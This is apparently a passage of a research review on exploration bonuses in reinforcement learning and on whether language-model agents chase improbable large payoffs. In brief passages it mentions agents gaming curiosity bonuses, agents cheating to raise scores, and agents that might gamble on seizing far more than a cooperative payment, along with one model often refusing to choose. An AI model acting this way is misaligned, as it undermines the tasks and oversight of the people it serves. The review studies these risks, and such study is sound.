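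In one experiment, the agents' hypotheses differed only in where the maze's single source of reward was. The source gave a reward at random three times out of four, so once an agent found it, the agent knew everything except whether the next reward would come. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there, and the logarithmic one received an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per step. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. With a broader set of hypotheses, this agent explored considerably more of the maze than the entropy-seeking agents did. In one run, it found the source early, ignored it and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

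That source yielded an average of 75 points per step, but the information-seeking agent mapped corridors instead, so rewarding an agent for information can also lead it away from the task. A television with a long but fixed programme would distract such an agent until it had learned the whole programme.

### What curiosity achieved in video games

Novelty and success often go together. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, rewarding them for prediction error, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game score only to judge the results. The agents scored higher than random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the program described the screen. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting more bricks creates more complicated patterns, while losing returns the player to a familiar starting screen. One explanation the researchers suggest is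 that designers arrange their games so that a curious player makes progress. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did no better than random play, or did worse.

Random network distillation raised the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But once it had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspected that the skull stayed interesting because the agent had rarely survived near it and so had seldom seen those screens.

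The same agent neglected a real payoff that required a long plan. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The agent rarely found this strategy. Its novelty bonus was too small to make up for the reward lost by saving the keys.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, suspected that some of the reported progress came from better learning programs and longer training. They added each bonus to the same program, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, the bonuses clearly beat *epsilon-greedy* exploration, which takes a random action now and then. A pseudo-count from 2016 did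 about as well there as the newer bonuses, reaching around 5,000 points.

The gains didn't carry over to other games. On five of six games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy exploration. On easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while prediction error and random network distillation matched epsilon-greedy. The comparison may understate how well random network distillation works, because it used only the basic bonus and about a tenth of the original training time. Still, it shows that success in one famous game is poor evidence that a bonus will help in others.

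### Losing the way back

*Go-Explore* (2019) proposed two reasons why curious agents leave promising places unexplored. One is *detachment*, in which the agent loses track of a place it should return to. Suppose it explores the first part of a corridor, collecting the novelty bonus there, and then happens to spend a long time in another corridor. The first part of the old corridor is no longer novel, so no bonus leads the agent back to the unexplored part beyond it.

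*Derailment* occurs when an agent's own experiments stop it from returning to a place it has already reached. If reaching a room takes 100 correct moves and the agent makes a random mistake on 5 per cent of its moves, it will get all 100 right only about once in 170 attempts.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has found and how it reached each one. It picks one of these places, returns to it without experimenting, explores from there, and adds anything new to the archive. The 2019 paper compares this to searching a house by turning on the lights in one room, then in adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit.

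*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reported that a later version of Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with a previous best of 11,618. Telling the program which room it was in, where it stood and which keys it held raised the average to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. In another test, a simulated robot arm received a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. Neither a standard learning program nor one with a count-based bonus found any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves with a fiftieth of that experience, and the robots trained on those solutions succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

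These tasks resemble the keypad in that only a long, specific series of actions brings the reward. But the reward is real, and agents usually fail because they never find it. Go-Explore's main version returns to a place by reloading a saved state of the simulator, so a failed search uses only computing time. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a version that finds its own way back, which an agent outside a simulator would need to do.

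The archive might not help with the keypad. In the Atari experiments, the program treats similar-looking screens as the same place. If a keypad looks the same after four correct presses as after none, the program can't save its progress, and ten random presses have about a one in a million chance of being correct.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Since 2018, much of the work on curiosity has focused on keeping noise from raising the bonus. One approach is to estimate how much of the prediction error is irreducible and subtract it. Another, which also goes back to Schmidhuber, is to reward the agent when its error falls. The agent then gets a bonus if its error in predicting a real corridor halves, but nothing if its error in predicting a random television stays at 0.25.

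A simple version of this compares the error on a single observation before and after one training step. That comparison is itself noisy, which may explain why it did worse than random movement on the 30 by 30 grid. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to predict the average error that the agent's model made before its latest update. Their bonus is

$$i = \text{expected log error before the update} - \text{log error now}.$$

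Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The single-observation version can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

An agent using the method explored a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions. It visited an average of 1,434 positions in a version with a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 in a version where standing still brought up a random photograph. Both were the best results of any method tested. Without noise, a rival method that rewards screens unlike earlier ones did slightly better.

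The same researchers measured how much of the possible range of positions and speeds each method explored in *Mountain Car*, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Without noise, their agent covered 76.5 per cent, while four of its six rivals covered between 82 and 91 per cent. The researchers then added an action that replaces the car's readings with random numbers. Their agent's coverage fell to 67 per cent, the next best fell from 91 to 61 per cent, and another rival fell from 91 to 13 per cent. Their agent's lead under noise is small compared with the variation between the five runs, but the noise clearly reduced its coverage less than it reduced the others'. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, where other methods needed at least 40 million.

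Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the error that will remain after training. The bonus is the current error minus this estimate. The critic's task is easier than the main model's because it only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict, not what the picture shows. In the random half of the grid, its estimate came within 5 per cent of the true noise level after about 400 of the 35,000 steps. The agent spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 43 per cent for an agent moving at random.

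That experiment didn't include the 2025 method, so we don't know which works better. The critic has also been tested only in this one small experiment, while Hou and colleagues tried their method on Atari games and other tasks with realistic images.

### Bonuses that cancel out

An agent that ignores noise can still waste time learning useless facts. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, address this by asking what a bonus ought to measure. They treat the agent's situation as a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is its physical state and h is everything it has observed. This is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. If V* is the value that a Bayes-optimal agent could expect from such a pair, and h₀ is the history before it has observed anything, then

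$$V^{*}(s,h) = \underbrace{V^{*}(s,h) - V^{*}(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^{*}(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is high near a known source of reward and low near a cliff edge. Watching a television that shows random pictures adds nothing to either part, because no picture would help the agent earn more. A bonus for prediction error misleads the agent by rewarding it for seeing the pictures as if they were valuable information.

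Since designers can't calculate V*, they have to make do with rough substitutes. Lidayan and colleagues show how to add one without changing what counts as the best behaviour. The designer chooses a *potential* φ(h), a score for what the agent has experienced so far, and pays the change in this score:

$$F_t = g\,\varphi(h_t) - \varphi(h_{t-1}),$$

where g is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is the number of levers the agent has tried, and g is 0.9. Pulling a new lever earns 0.9 more than repeating an old one. But it also raises the potential by 1 for good, which lowers the bonus by 0.1 at every later step. The discounted total of those reductions is exactly 0.9, so the bonus cancels out over the agent's life. It can still encourage a learner that hasn't yet worked out the long-term consequences of its actions.

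They prove that bonuses of this form, and only these, are guaranteed to leave the Bayes-optimal way of learning unchanged in every problem. If the potential also never falls and has an upper limit, an ordinary learning program can't end up with a final policy that collects the bonus at the expense of the task. But the agent may still waste a lot of time before it reaches that policy. On the keypad, the number of codes tried is a suitable potential, and it keeps rising for about a million tests.

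In one experiment, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, 10 per pull. With a bonus based on a potential that counted the levers tried, a standard learning program tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. A second bonus, ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, rewarded variety. With this bonus, the program kept switching between the right lever and the others. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in turn earns a bonus of about 23 per step, more than twice the reward from the right lever.

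In *Mountain Car*, a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the program to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. When the bonus was instead based on a potential equal to the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the program learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without a bonus.

This method deals only with waste caused by the bonus. If the prize is large enough that a Bayes-optimal agent would spend four months trying codes, a bonus that cancels out does not change that decision.

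### Untried actions that look too good

In practice, the closest thing to a long-shot hypothesis is an untried action whose estimated value is too high. Many learning programs store an estimated value for each action and correct it only after taking that action. Designers sometimes set the starting estimates high so that the program tries everything at least once. This is a practical form of optimism, the theoretical rule that leads an agent to test every code.

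Such an estimate has no probability attached to it, and a single failure may not correct it. Suppose a lever never gives a reward, the program's starting estimate for it is 100, and each pull moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. If another lever always gives a reward of 1, the program pulls the useless lever 44 times before the estimate for it falls below 1. With a hundred useless levers and a separate estimate for each, the program makes 4,400 such pulls. A neural network usually applies what it learns about one action to similar ones, so it may stop pulling all the levers much sooner, including one that gives a reward.

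Lidayan and colleagues observed a learning program over-valuing exploration. They used another program to train it to choose between two slot machines over ten plays. One machine, chosen at random, paid 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Early in training, the program switched machines too often, and it only gradually learned to settle on one. After a first win, staying pays 82 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for switching. Switching also teaches the player nothing extra, because a win on one machine is as informative as a loss on the other. A potential based on plays of the first machine to pay helped the program learn this faster. When the researchers instead added the number of those plays directly to the reward as a bonus, the program learned to stay with the first machine that paid, even if it was the poor one.

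The Bayesian agents in mazes come closer to pursuing a promised task reward, since some of them left a source of reward they had found to look for a better one. In mazes without randomness, Aslanides and colleagues found that a Bayesian agent that considered every location equally likely often went deep into the maze before checking all the nearby tiles. An agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted checked the nearby tiles first and earned significantly more reward. Part of the difference came from the Bayesian agent's approximate planning, which worked badly once the agent had ruled out most of its hypotheses.

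None of these experiments involved an enormous payoff. The largest single reward in the mazes was 100 points. In the Atari comparison by Taïga and colleagues, the learning program couldn't represent a total future value above 10, however many points a sequence of moves would earn, so in practice it had a bounded utility function.

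## Do language-model agents chase unlikely payoffs or neglect them?

Language-model agents mostly explore too little when they have to learn by trial and error. When researchers instead describe the odds and prizes to them in words, the results are mixed. Some models turn down a 1 per cent chance of a fortune for a much smaller sure sum, while others would stake nearly all their money on a game they would almost certainly lose. Nobody appears to have published a test of how a language model responds to a real Pascal's mugging, with a minute probability of a vast payoff.

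### Settling too early

Researchers often test exploration by showing a model the results so far from a set of slot machines and asking which one to play next. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often committed early to a worse machine when their instructions gave a broad goal and didn't mention exploring.

A model can also reason correctly and then act against that reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) tested Gemma2 27B with UCB, an optimistic rule that gives extra credit to machines with few plays. The model's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but in 58 per cent of those cases it then greedily chose the best machine it had already tried when the rule favoured another. Reinforcement learning on smaller Gemma2 models' own reasoning reduced their regret and weakened, but didn't remove, their habit of repeating the most common action in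 the record.

More recent results show large differences between models. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the options had names that were either helpful or misleading about which was best. The table gives the results after nine turns of a three-option task set in the clothing trade, with regret normalised.

| Model | Names | Options tried | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Helpful | 1.0 | 0.00 |
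| OLMo-3.1-32B | Misleading | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Helpful | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | Misleading | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Helpful | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Misleading | 2.9 | 0.22 |

OLMo stayed with one option throughout, while Gemini tried nearly all of them. When the names were helpful, OLMo's approach was ideal and Gemini did slightly worse. When they weren't, OLMo did very badly and Gemini did much better. An agent that sticks with one of three options is unlikely to work through a million keypad codes.

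### Thompson sampling in plain language

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had language models carry out the steps of Thompson sampling instead of relying on them to explore on their own. The agent's beliefs are a written summary of the known facts about the task and the remaining uncertainty. Each episode then has three steps.

1. One model reads the summary and writes down a plausible hypothesis, such as a particular code for a lock.
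2. A second model chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true.
3. A third model reads what happened and revises the summary.

No model is told to explore. Exploration comes from drawing different hypotheses, so it fails if the first model keeps writing the same one. This happened in a test with five slot machines, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and the rest 40 per cent. When the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 1 or below, the hypotheses tended to favour whichever machine had won most often so far, and the agent became greedy. At 1.2, the agent had less regret over 100 plays than ordinary Thompson sampling, though the researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from 20 runs.

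### A lock that gives hints

In the main test of search, the agent had eight attempts to open a lock with a code of three different digits. There are 720 such codes. After each digit, the agent learned whether that digit was in the right place, belonged elsewhere in the code or wasn't in the code at all. The agent earned a reward of 1 for opening the lock and nothing otherwise.

Arumugam and Griffiths compared their agent with three others, all using GPT-4o. Reflexion writes advice to itself after each episode. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) shows the model some or all of its past episodes. In-context policy iteration (ICPI) has models predict the results of possible actions and picks the action with the best predicted results.

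Across 20 codes, the Thompson-sampling agent searched most effectively. ICPI never received a reward and ended up acting randomly. Reflexion's early advice was to try untested digits, but included no plan for doing so. ICRL did worse when it was given fewer of its past episodes.

The hints make this lock very different from the keypad. Any first attempt rules out at least 510 of the 720 codes. An agent that enters 012, 345 and 678 knows which digits are in the code, and then needs at most two more attempts to get them in order. Without hints, each failure would rule out only one code, and eight attempts would open the lock only 1.1 per cent of the time. If all the codes were equally likely, no agent could do better than that.

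The agent also has no reason to hesitate, because it knows that a code exists and gives up no reward by searching for it. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent searches, but it can't show whether the agent would give up good rewards to pursue an improbable prize.

Thompson sampling has a weakness even here. The agent enters only codes that might be correct, so once it knows a digit's place, it keeps entering that digit there instead of using the position to test another. Arumugam and Griffiths also built an agent that weighs the expected loss from each action against the information it would provide, and this agent opened the lock sooner.

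Another test of the same idea used eleven slot machines. One of the first ten pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing. The eleventh pays 1 divided by twice the winning machine's number, so a payment of 0.1 means machine 5 is the winner. Thompson sampling never plays the eleventh machine, for the same reason it never passes in the suitcase example. The information-weighing agent played it once and then immediately switched to the winning machine.

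### Small rewards nearby, larger ones upstream

The Thompson-sampling agent also did better than the other agents at *Wordle*, where the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and gets similar hints. When the other agents switched to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, they still had no statistically significant lead over the Thompson-sampling agent with GPT-4o.

In a customer-service task, the agent had to find the cause of a fault by asking questions and suggesting solutions. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and their probabilities, but sometimes left out the real one. With these lists, the agent did no worse than its rivals. When the researchers made sure the list included the real cause, the agent did far better than its rivals.

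The *RiverSwim* task comes closest to the keypad agent's choice between a wage and a prize. A swimmer can earn 0.005 by staying at the downstream end of a river, or 1 by reaching the upstream end. Each attempt to move upstream has a 35 per cent chance of success. Even in a river with just three positions, Reflexion stopped trying to move upstream after some failures and took the small reward. ICRL did the same in 60 per cent of its runs and found the best policy in just over a quarter.

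The Thompson-sampling agent also did badly with GPT-4o, but with a stronger model, o1-mini, it matched a conventional program using the same method. It failed again when the researchers added a fourth position, partly because it planned poorly and partly because its hypotheses kept including nonexistent moves that led to imaginary rewards. These hypotheses are the closest in the experiments to improbable ones that promise large payoffs, but no reward in the task exceeds 1.

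### Exploration during training

Exploration also matters during a language model's training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Training can't reinforce a correct solution that the model never writes. Suppose the model has a one in a million chance of finding the solution on each attempt and writes 16 answers each time it sees the problem. On average, it would have to see the problem 62,500 times before it wrote one correct answer.

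Training can make such solutions even rarer. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes how continued training pushes a model towards a single standard way of solving each problem. The model's first answer may improve while its answers become less varied.

Researchers measure the effect with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), models often do worse after reinforcement learning than before it when k is large, such as 512. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt before training, and afterwards always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Training then raises its score from 1 to 50 per cent with one attempt per problem, but lowers it from 99.4 to 50 per cent with 512 attempts.

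The same paper reports that the loss of variety spreads to problems the model hasn't solved yet, where variety matters most. Bonuses for rarely seen final answers can help, but they don't guarantee that the finished model gives varied answers. A version of the bonus that compares answers within each batch gave a better balance between accuracy and variety.

Researchers have adapted many of the bonuses used in video games, including random network distillation, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) recounts. *CDE* (2025) uses the model's surprise at its own answer. If the model gave the answer's T words or word fragments the probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ as it wrote them, the bonus before any adjustment is

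$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi_t .$$

The bonus has no upper limit, so one very unlikely word can dominate it. If 19 words of a 20-word answer each had a probability of one half and the other had a probability of one in a trillion, that one word would account for two thirds of the bonus.

CDE caps its bonus for surprising answers at a fixed fraction of the task reward, because adding the bonus directly can make training unstable. An answer with a task reward of zero therefore earns no bonus, however surprising it is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses a penalty to stop a few extremely improbable words from dominating a similar reward.

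Other methods reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures novelty using the 100 words or word fragments in an answer that had the lowest probability under a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *Rewarding the Rare* uses another model to group answers by strategy, and gives more weight to correct answers from small groups. If seven correct answers use algebra and one uses geometry, the geometry answer affects training more than each algebra answer does.

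A bonus for novelty doesn't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested one on an agent that answers questions by looking up paragraphs. The agent earned 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for finding a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. With 64 attempts per problem, the agent trained with the bonus solved four problems that the original model couldn't, but failed on three that the original model could solve. Training on correct answers alone produced a larger gain. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left the bonus little to add.

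The rewards in this kind of training are usually small and fixed, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model learns nothing from them about whether to pursue an improbable answer for an enormous reward.

### When a model knows the odds

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked models to advise someone choosing between a gamble and a sure payment. One gamble offered a 1 per cent chance of 10 million dollars, another offered a 1 per cent chance of 1 billion dollars, and three offered better odds of 1,000 dollars. All 29 models that passed the researchers' checks for competence and consistency were cautious on average, and were willing to swap a gamble for a sure payment between 5 and 51 per cent below its expected value.

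Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble. Taking the sure payment is sensible advice for most people, so recommending it doesn't show that the models neglect small probabilities. A 1 per cent chance is also far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. The models' answers about gambles didn't predict how risky their advice was on people's real dilemmas, so they may not predict what an agent would do either.

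In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, whose expected winnings are infinite. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount and the median was 10 dollars, which looks like ordinary human caution.

But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid its exact expected value of 21 dollars. At least eleven of them must have bid more for the limited game than for the original, although the limited game can never pay more, so those models' low bids for the original can't have come from a consistent way of valuing gambles. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have learned what a reasonable answer looks like.

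Many models also lost their caution when the researchers told them how much money they had, and 13 of the 28 bid nearly all of it. A player who pays 10,000 dollars for one game has only one chance in 8,192 of winning the money back. These bids are the clearest sign so far that a language model might chase an unlikely payoff, but most of the models had to answer with a number without reasoning first, and none was spending real money.

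Newer models may be more vulnerable to such offers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on the study's scale. Many of the latest models seem to calculate the expected number of tokens, dollars or computer chips from each option and choose the option with the larger number. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

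If a model applied the same calculation to a mugger's offer of a huge but very unlikely payoff, it would pay. Nobody has shown that a model would do this, because these gambles all had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues say that very small chances of extreme payoffs still need study. Cases in which agents cheat to raise their scores don't settle whether agents chase unlikely payoffs, since an agent may cheat because it expects to succeed.

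Developers can also train a model to be cautious. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted agents that would accept a modest payment for cooperating with people over a gamble on seizing far more. They trained four models to match a written description of a character whose utility for x dollars is

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}.$$

This utility never exceeds zero, which limits what any promise is worth. A 1 per cent chance of even a googol dollars is worth about one dollar to such an agent. A one in a million chance is worth a hundredth of a cent.

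On versions of the test with an altered format, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent or less for models trained on examples in the original format. After training, the larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable bets. Some of the tests involved astronomical sums, but a sample question gave the riskier option a 78 per cent chance of success, far higher than the odds in a Pascal's mugging.

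The utility function has no lower limit, so an agent that followed it exactly would still be open to threats. It would pay about $8,600 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000.
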